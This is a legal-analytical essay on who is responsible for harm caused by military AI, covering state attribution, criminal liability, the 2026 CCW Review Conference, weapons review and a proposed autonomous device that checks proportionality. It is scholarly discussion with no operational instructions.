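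The disagreement could matter in a dispute between states. Under Boutin's premise, a government could argue that its software misread an image for reasons nobody can explain, and that no human decision caused the deaths. The claimant could point to the decision to deploy the software, but might have to show who made it and on what information, which armed forces rarely disclose. Under Gaeta's approach, it is enough that the armed forces carried out the attack. Gaeta calls it a "dangerous intellectual exercise" even to suggest otherwise, though Boutin's article denies that a responsibility gap exists.

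Boutin's focus on the people who buy and deploy military AI is still useful, but mostly for deciding whether there was a breach. It helps identify who failed to take precautions and what the state would have to change to prevent another breach.

### Pacholska's villagers

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, agrees that states are responsible and thinks military AI raises no unique problem for this area of law. The article is built around an imaginary attack in which State Alpha guards a base near the front with a close-in weapon system. Navies already use such systems against incoming missiles, but this one can also identify people as threats. Villagers flee towards the base after dark, carrying machetes to protect themselves from an armed group. The system marks them as a possible target, and they do not react to lights and audio warnings.

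Pacholska gives the story two endings. In one, the commander asks human sentries to check. They wrongly confirm that the group is hostile, and the commander authorises the attack. In the other, a fully autonomous version of the system fires without separate confirmation.

When the system fires on its own, Pacholska finds a breach of both precautions and distinction, because Alpha clearly did not do everything feasible to verify the target. The commander's decision to use the weapon is enough to attribute the conduct to Alpha, without proof of fault or a causal link. Boutin reaches the same practical result for air defence, but relies on a causal premise.

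The ending with the sentries is more troubling because Alpha may not be responsible for killing the civilians it aimed at. Pacholska considers it defensible to say that there was no breach of distinction if the commander took every feasible precaution and made an honest and reasonable mistake. Pacholska's evidence includes a 2005 award in which the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property but found no proof that Eritrea meant to target civilians. Pacholska also cites a 2017 ruling of the High Court in London and the official positions of Israel, New Zealand and the United States, but describes this support as modest. Gaeta disagrees, holding that even reasonable mistakes do not excuse an attack on civilians under many of the relevant rules.

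This dispute matters more for victims than the one about causation. If Pacholska is right about mistakes, a state can admit that the attack was its own and still owe nothing. States that pay compensation for such attacks often do so without accepting legal responsibility, so the payments do not show whether the law required them.

Pacholska says the gap has nothing to do with AI, because it makes no legal difference whether the wrong information came from a sentry or from software. That is the correct rule, but Woodcock's warning that machine errors may come to count as reasonable mistakes suggests that AI could make the existing gap much bigger. An army may install the same faulty model at fifty bases, so it could cause many more mistakes than one tired sentry.

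It is also unclear when a state is responsible for a malfunction. Pacholska notes that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical failure as *force majeure*, an event beyond the state's control that excuses the result. Gaeta doubts that a state could easily meet the strict conditions for this excuse when an autonomous weapon hits the wrong target. It is also unsettled whether wrong intelligence from an AI surveillance system is a mistake of fact or a technical error. Pacholska leaves that question for further research, although she identifies faulty intelligence as the most frequent cause of such incidents.

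Pacholska proposes reading Article 4 as covering "organs or agents" and treating future weapons that could rewrite their own rules of operation as agents. Pacholska presents this as a proposal for how the law should develop and denies that it would give machines any moral status. The proposal is meant to be fair to commanders, who might otherwise face charges because a tested and approved weapon failed unexpectedly. Boutin would instead apply Article 8 to a machine agent, but only reluctantly.

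The motive is not very convincing. Pacholska has already explained that state responsibility does not depend on anyone's guilt, so a state could be held responsible for the commander's decision even if no military court convicted the commander.

### Commanders and programmers

The gap is most likely to be real in criminal law. Marta Bo's work, as Gaeta summarises it, explains why. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to direct attacks *intentionally* against civilians. If "intentionally" includes the most serious forms of risk-taking, judges can punish most indiscriminate attacks, but if it means only that the attacker wanted to hit civilians or was practically certain of doing so, most fall outside the crime.

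A commander might release an autonomous weapon over a town, knowing that it sometimes misidentifies farm vehicles as armoured ones. The commander does not want to kill farmers and cannot predict whether the weapon will make that error today. A conviction is possible on the wide reading of intent but very difficult on the narrow one. Gaeta points out that a commander who knowingly keeps using a system that has already struck the wrong targets could have the required intent.

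Bo also considers programmers, who partly decide how a weapon applies the law and reacts to its surroundings. Because this control continues after a soldier has the weapon, Bo thinks the law could hold programmers liable for war crimes if they could have foreseen that the technology might lead to one. Gaeta is sceptical, because a war crime must have a link to an armed conflict, and most programmers do their work in peacetime, before anyone knows where the weapon will be used. As a possible solution, Gaeta suggests exploring whether the duty of weapons review in Article 36 could apply to the individuals who develop and acquire weapons.

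Bo's approach seems strongest when applied to engineers who have reports of a system's errors and update it during a war. More people may be in that position as armed forces adjust software in the field.

### Partners and suppliers

A state may also be responsible in connection with what someone else did. In that case, it answers for its own failure rather than for the other's act as such.

Under Article 16 of the Commission's rules, a state must not knowingly help another to commit a wrongful act. Boutin gives the example of a state that sends a coalition partner lists of possible targets, on the understanding that the partner will verify them. If the partner attacks without adequate human approval, the state that sent the lists is responsible once it becomes aware of this, for instance because the same kind of mistake keeps happening. A state that keeps tolerating an ally's biased system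 after learning of its results is in a similar position.

Article 16 requires actual knowledge, which gives partners a reason not to look too closely. The duty in the Geneva Conventions to ensure respect for humanitarian law is stricter on Boutin's reading, because it also covers a state that should have known. How far this duty extends to the conduct of other states is open to argument. Boutin would also apply the Arms Trade Treaty to exports of AI components of weapons. The treaty forbids a transfer if the exporting state knows that the buyer will use the items for war crimes, and otherwise requires a risk assessment.

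States' main duty regarding companies comes from human rights law, which requires them to take reasonable steps, chiefly through regulation, to stop businesses within their jurisdiction from contributing to violations. Boutin would include firms with no defence business, because armed forces can use many civilian products, such as Clearview AI's facial recognition, which Ukraine began using in 2022. A state that develops or buys a system itself has separate duties that arise before deployment.

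Boutin expects governments to blame each other when a company operates in several countries, and argues that each must regulate whatever is within its own jurisdiction. This may not be enough, because a company can train a model in one state, run it on servers in another and sell it through a third. Each government may regulate its own part reasonably without anyone examining the whole. Victims would also still have a claim only against states.

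### Weapons without a link to an operator

León Castellanos-Jankiewicz approached the problem more pessimistically in a November 2026 op-ed. Besides the Bakhmut swarm, the op-ed discusses a Russian drone, steered by an Nvidia chip, that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. According to the Asser Institute's summary, Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that current treaty proposals concentrate on keeping humans in control and neglect weapons that operate unobserved and without that control, and that the human soldier who makes a deliberate choice is becoming "an obsolete legal fiction". The op-ed calls for enforceable obligations on states that deploy unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that develop them.

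The two incidents support this only in part. At Bakhmut the reported dead were combatants, so the deaths alone do not show that anyone broke the law. In Zaporizhzhia civilians died, but if Russian forces launched the drone, Boutin, Pacholska and Gaeta would all attribute the attack to Russia, even though the drone had no communications link. An investigator would still lack a record of what the drone detected, and a court or other body with the power to make Russia pay reparations.

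The case for new rules is stronger for individuals and companies. Criminal law depends on human intent, and the law of state responsibility does not make a manufacturer pay. A liability rule would still have to specify which manufacturer is liable, because the supplier of a general-purpose chip had far less influence on that attack than whoever wrote the targeting software.

Industry was also the subject of a panel planned for 1 December 2026 in Amsterdam. The Asser Institute's *Who builds the war machine?* (2026) explains that companies supply armed forces with cloud computing, platform services and decision-support tools, and may work alongside those forces. The organisers wanted to discuss who is accountable from development to use. They invited Woodcock, Frank Slijper of PAX and Edward Madziwa of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. The discussion was to build on recent publications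 about technology companies and military AI, including one by Woodcock and one by Bo and Laura Bruun.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

The op-ed appeared as the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons opened in Geneva. According to a United Nations transcript, on 4 September an expert group had adopted by consensus a report that contained elements for a possible instrument on autonomous weapons but left its legal nature undecided. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed that the conference launch negotiations.

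On 21 November the states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty. Decisions under the Convention require consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block them.

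*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed during the last night. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his account is openly critical. At about two in the morning, the draft still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and both were gone by half past three. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) lists Israel, along with Russia and the United States, among the arms producers whose opposition weakened the text.

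Løvold also reports that the draft had earlier narrowed towards clarifying existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Clarification might be enough for attributing attacks to states, since the lawyers already agree on nearly every result. But it would not create the company liability that Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants. Løvold expects states that want firmer rules to look for them outside the Convention.

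## Can the law of war be built into military AI before it is used?

The rules on attribution matter once something has gone wrong, but Boutin argues that a state's duties begin much earlier, when its officials write the requirements for a system or sign a contract to buy one. The duty she describes, *compliance-by-design*, is to build the law into a system from the outset, and it continues through development, training and testing. Her legal argument is fairly strong, but it is less clear whether engineers can build such a system. DILEMA's computer scientists explored the question by designing a weapon that would check its own attacks against humanitarian law.

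### Duties before anyone is harmed

A state breaks the ban on attacking civilians only when it attacks them. Boutin relies instead on duties to take active steps, which apply during development and purchase:

- For Boutin, the duty in the Geneva Conventions to ensure respect for humanitarian law includes training algorithms to the law's standards and refusing technology that cannot meet them.
- States' human rights duties apply at this stage too, including to civilian software that an army adopts later.
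- Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a legal check of new weapons, means and methods of warfare.

Under the International Law Commission's rules, a state is responsible for breaching an obligation even if nobody suffers damage. Suppose a defence ministry trains a target-recognition model only on pictures of soldiers, never tests how it classifies civilians, and orders ten thousand copies. By Boutin's argument, the ministry has already failed in its duty of diligence, even though no unit has switched the software on. If the ministry bought the model from a company instead, it would still have to test it and ask how the company made it, and Boutin does not accept secrecy or technical complexity as an excuse.

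Boutin says that if a system cannot comply with a rule, the state must stop developing it or redesign it so that humans are involved enough to achieve compliance. A state that does neither breaches its duty of diligence.

A state that tested carefully and still got an unpredictable system has probably met that duty. Boutin therefore raises the possibility of *strict liability*, under which a state would be responsible for harm however careful it had been, as in some rules on environmentally hazardous activities. Existing law does not impose strict liability for military AI, so states would have to agree on new rules. Boutin suggests the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons as one place to discuss them, but agreement looks distant after the Convention's conference in November 2026.

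Compliance-by-design has two weaknesses. The first is that it is hard to enforce, because before anyone is harmed there is no victim to complain, and the evidence is in procurement files that governments keep secret. The second is that humanitarian law requires attacks to be lawful, and an attack can be lawful even if the law is not built into the software. For example, an army can lawfully use a crude sensor in the right place. Boutin's option of adding human involvement allows for this, so the duty she proposes is best understood as applying to the people and software together.

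### Does Article 36 cover software that only advises?

Boutin thinks Article 36 arguably extends to AI that is not a weapon, and cites Klonowska, who wrote a paper on the question for the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law*. According to Woodcock, Klonowska called at the 2023 REAIM panel for a broad reading that covers decision-support systems critical to targeting. She argued that these systems substantially affect the means and methods of warfare, even though they are not weapons. The DILEMA Statement makes a similar recommendation.

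The first difficulty is that the article does not define "means" or "method". Lawyers usually take a means of warfare to be a weapon or the equipment that delivers it, and a method to be the way forces use it. On a narrow reading, a program that marks a house as a command post is neither. It informs a decision, as a map or an informant does, and nobody expects a legal review of every map. Klonowska's word "critical" helps limit the duty, though someone still has to decide which systems are critical. Her reading is most convincing for software that produces the list officers choose targets from, because an army that adopts it has changed its method of selecting whom to attack.

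State practice provides little evidence for or against Klonowska's reading. Only a minority of states are known to have a regular procedure for reviewing weapons, and they seldom publish the results. The United States, which runs Project Maven, reviews weapons under its own policy but has not ratified the Protocol.

Even a thorough review has limits, because reviewers judge a weapon for its intended use. In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers give the example of the inaccurate Scud missiles that Iraq fired at Israeli cities during the Gulf War. The same missile might pass a review if its designers meant it only for places without civilians. Likewise, a commander would learn little about using image-recognition software in a city from a review of its use in a desert.

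### A weapon that checks its own attacks

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers wanted to answer the common claim that programmers cannot turn distinction and proportionality into software. They deliberately chose the most ambitious case and designed a device that takes over all of a commander's functions in an attack. An army could also use parts of the device separately, for example to advise on proportionality.

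The design follows NATO's targeting cycle. Commanders analyse their goals, then the possible targets, then the available weapons. They match weapons to targets, carry out the attack and assess the result. They apply the principle of distinction when they analyse targets and the principle of proportionality when they compare weapons. They must repeat these checks until it is too late to call off the attack.

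In *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (2023), Zurek, Kwik and van Engers turn this into a sequence of steps for software. Its inputs are intelligence about the situation, the commander's goals and a list of what weapons treaties forbid.

1. The device generates the available attacks, each a combination of target, weapon, ammunition and means of delivery.
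2. A distinction filter removes attacks aimed at people or objects that the law protects.
3. A prediction module estimates the possible results of each remaining attack, with their probabilities.
4. An evaluation module scores each result for military advantage and for the well-being of civilians. The device then averages the scores, giving more weight to likelier results.
5. Five tests run side by side. Three come from Article 57 of the Protocol and from proportionality, one checks the commander's goals, and one checks the weapons treaties.
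6. The device ranks the attacks that pass every test by military advantage. If none passes, it has no lawful attack that would achieve the goals.

The early steps can use machine learning, which works better on a confusing battlefield but is hard to explain. The five tests use explicit logical rules, so an investigator can later see which tests an attack passed or failed.

In the 2022 design, the main legal tests are short. IH stands for the expected incidental harm to civilians and MA for the expected military advantage:

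- **Choice of target:** if two targets offer a similar MA, attack the one with the lower IH.
- **Proportionality:** an attack is legal if IH ÷ MA ≤ p, where p is the highest acceptable ratio.
- **Minimising harm:** choose the attack with the lowest IH ÷ MA.

### The hotel and the museum

Zurek and colleagues mention a case in which the enemy's high command meets in a hotel with civilians inside, or in a museum full of art. They do not run it through the model or give it scores. They do observe that every commander would prefer five civilian deaths to ten, so suppose that one missile would probably kill five guests and a large bomb ten. With invented scores of one point of harm per death and 100 points for hitting the high command, the calculation looks like this:

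| Attack on the hotel | IH | MA | IH ÷ MA | Legal if p = 0.07? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | 5 | 100 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Large bomb | 10 | 100 | 0.10 | No |

The first step is distinction. The hotel can be a military objective while the high command is using it, so the filter should allow an attack on the meeting and remove one on the hotel next door. Zurek and colleagues assume that the filter works. They expect software to manage easier tasks soon, such as telling military aircraft from civilian ones, but concede that it is much harder to recognise whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting.

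The missile then passes the proportionality test and the bomb fails. The missile also has the lower ratio, so it is the better choice for minimising harm. But these results depend on p and on the value assigned to the high command, and the law doesn't specify either number. If the high command is worth only 50 points, perhaps because its deputies can take over within the hour, the ratios double and both attacks become illegal. If p is 0.2 instead, both are proportionate even at 50 points.

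The museum makes the problem worse. Suppose the high command will meet there tomorrow, when the building is otherwise empty, and the military advantage would be the same. The device attacks the museum if the collection counts for four points of harm, but if it counts for six, the device attacks the hotel and probably kills five people. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that equally reasonable commanders might disagree about such cases.

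Formulas can also contain mistakes. As printed, the 2023 version of the proportionality test appears to be backwards, because it approves an attack only if the military advantage is *no greater* than p times the score for civilian well-being. An attack could therefore fail because its military advantage is too great. The 2022 version has the comparison the right way round.

Requiring an attack to pass every test at once causes another problem. Suppose the device could also shoot a lone sentry, with almost no risk to civilians and almost no military advantage. If that option has the lowest ratio, the missile fails the test on minimising harm. The sentry option fails to meet the commander's goals, so the device has no attack left. Programmers could repair both faults, and the second at least does not endanger the hotel guests. But because such faults can occur, lawyers and logicians would have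 to check the code line by line, as Kwik and colleagues recommend.

### Who sets the scores?

Zurek and colleagues see the scoring as the main difficulty, more than the comparison that follows. Their two solutions are to have a commander set the scores or to have the device do so, using a formula or a model trained on examples that people have labelled. If the device sets them, human judgement influences the scores only indirectly, and the three researchers leave open whether this amounts to human control.

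Davison, the Red Cross adviser, said at the REAIM panel that programmers cannot code a legal judgement and that software only ever provides a "technical proxy" that supports one. This objection applies directly to the second solution. In the hotel case, 100 points is a proxy for what the attack would gain that night. The people who label the examples could also pass on their mistakes to the software.

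Zurek and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that human commanders cannot explain exactly how much weight they give to each waiter or staff officer either, and that the law requires only that the judgement be reasonable. But a commander may notice something that nobody thought to score, such as the fact that the high command has come to the hotel to negotiate a ceasefire. At the same panel, van Diggelen suggested that software could calculate safety or mission effectiveness while the user makes the value judgements. That would fit the first solution, in which the commander sets the scores.

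Boutin accepts that distinction and proportionality may not be reducible to code. A committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) thought a well-designed weapon could respect distinction, but that proportionality depends more on values and interpretation than on numbers. DILEMA's own researchers have also worked on modelling proportionality. *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022), by Woodcock with Zurek, Pacholska and van Engers, discusses a model for weighing harm against advantage and raises problems of explanation and of the "reasonable commander" standard. Woodcock later argued that proportionality requires human judgement.

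*Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* complicates the objection by arguing that legal thinking about proportionality already rests on cost-benefit analysis, which is why AI suits it so well. If that is right, the formula exaggerates a habit lawyers already had. This weakens the contrast between numerical software and purely qualitative law, though it gives no reason to trust the score of 100.

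These doubts are very serious for a device that decides alone whether to strike an occupied hotel, but much less serious for one with a narrow task. Kwik and colleagues point out that a weapon with poor recognition may still be lawful underwater, and that the tests for incidental harm do not apply where there are no civilians. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) similarly argues that critics define autonomous weapons too broadly and overlook how armed forces develop and deploy them. For now, engineers can probably build in limits on place, time and type of target more reliably than other parts of the law.

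### How much testing would be enough?

The two design papers specify a device but do not build it or simulate an attack. The related *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022) reports an experimental verification of a system for controlling compliance, and Zurek and colleagues say that earlier work tested some of the legal checks experimentally. Such experiments can show that the logic handles its inputs correctly, but not that the inputs are right. The three researchers postponed experiments on obtaining the scoring function.

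Kwik and colleagues would verify the two halves separately, using formal and legal checks for the rules and statistical tests for the modules that recognise, predict and score. Pavlin's warning at the panel about a 99.9 per cent requirement concerns the statistical half. Engineers who know everything about how a system functions, as in aviation, can calculate much of its behaviour in advance, but they remain uncertain about how AI that relies on statistics will behave.

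To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails in fewer than one in a thousand cases in one kind of situation, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. With ten kinds of terrain, ten combinations of weather and light, and ten types of target, there are a thousand kinds of situation, which require about three million trials. Testers can reduce the number if they have good reason to think that results carry over from one situation to another, and simulation makes trials cheaper. But an enemy who learns how the system works will look for a situation that the testers left out.

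Errors can also add up. If four modules in a row are each right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all four are right in only about 81 per cent of cases.

### Checking again after every change

A test result applies to the version tested. In the 2025 Asser Institute interview *The calls for ‘human judgement’ in AI warfare are not matched*, Klonowska explains that past reliability does not make a system safe in future, because developers train it on new data, enemies change tactics or try to fool it, and new weapons appear on the battlefield.

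In a 2025 paper written for the DILEMA book, Kwik proposes *iterative assessment*, meaning that armed forces should keep assessing an AI system instead of relying on a single approval. The image-recognition software approved for the desert would need a new assessment before a unit took it into a city, and another after engineers retrained it on pictures of streets. The idea fits Boutin's duty, which continues throughout development, and the targeting cycle, which already ends with an assessment that feeds into the next attack. Researchers at HCSS similarly called for continuous legal reviews of modified autonomous weapons, as Willemsen (2026) reports in *Human Responsibility and Accountability*.

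It is hard to decide which changes should require a new assessment. If every update does, a system that engineers retrain weekly would need more than 150,000 of Pavlin's trials a year for a single kind of situation. If only major updates do, fifty small ones may add up to a different system that nobody has reviewed. A workable rule would probably require a short set of fixed tests after each update and a full review at regular intervals, and would give someone the power to withdraw the system when it fails.

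### Klonowska on techno-legal tinkering

In *Techno-legal tinkering in war*, Klonowska (2026) studied how armed forces use decision-support systems in practice. She combined legal analysis with field observations and 16 interviews, held between January 2022 and August 2024, mostly with American and Dutch military practitioners. Eight of the interviewees are anonymous. The others include a commander of the US Navy's Task Force 59 and the head of data science and AI at NATO's communications agency. Klonowska also spent three months at the US Military Academy at West Point. Suppliers' engineers are central to her argument, but the list of interviewees identifies nobody as an employee of a company that sells the software.

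Klonowska uses the term *techno-legal tinkering* for the continual, experimental work of modifying, retraining and fine-tuning AI models, which also shapes legal norms. This work is necessary because training data rarely match battlefield conditions. Software engineers already adjust systems at the front when performance drops.

Suppose a model trained on summer images misses tanks in the snow. Engineers retrain it, and it now finds the tanks but also mistakes snow-covered tractors for tanks. They promise to fix that error next month. Each defect looks temporary, so the army keeps using the model, although some level of error never goes away. Klonowska argues that the promise of gradual improvement hides lasting flaws and makes the risks seem normal. Commanders may then come to believe that a reasonable commander accepts that level of error, and the legal standard shifts without any state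 deciding to change it.

Klonowska found that confidence scores often frustrated users, and that armed forces experimented with setting a threshold in advance so that users would reject the system less often. Under Additional Protocol I, soldiers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. An engineer who sets the screen to show every suspected fighter scored above 80 per cent, but hides the score, helps decide how much doubt the officer will feel. Klonowska warns that such a score does not correspond to the legal idea of doubt, because its reliability depends on where and how people use the system.

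In the 2025 interview, Klonowska also doubted that states that buy AI for speed would add procedures that slow it down. Some states are running "trust calibration" projects to make sure decision-makers adopt the systems. This is a problem for iterative assessment, which works only if armed forces are willing to stop.

The thesis also challenges the idea of compliance-by-design. Boutin treats the law as fixed and asks engineers to adjust the system until it complies. Klonowska finds that attempts to program reasonableness do not produce an objective standard, because developers' choices of data and model become part of the result. In the hotel case, for example, whoever gave the high command 100 points would have helped decide what counts as a proportionate attack.

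Klonowska's legal analysis finds that these systems have mixed effects. Errors can lead to more civilian casualties, but software that traces an attack's indirect consequences can broaden what a commander has to consider. She does not conclude that armed forces should stop using the systems, and instead proposes a standard of *reasonable reliance*, under which commanders must actively ask whether they should depend on the system in the situation at hand. The standard is sensible, but it puts much of the burden back on the officer, who has five minutes and one screen.

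The interviews are good evidence that armed forces adjust thresholds and struggle with uncertainty, but weaker evidence that legal norms have already changed. To show that, a researcher would need to compare legal advice or investigations from before and after a system came into use, and armed forces rarely release either.
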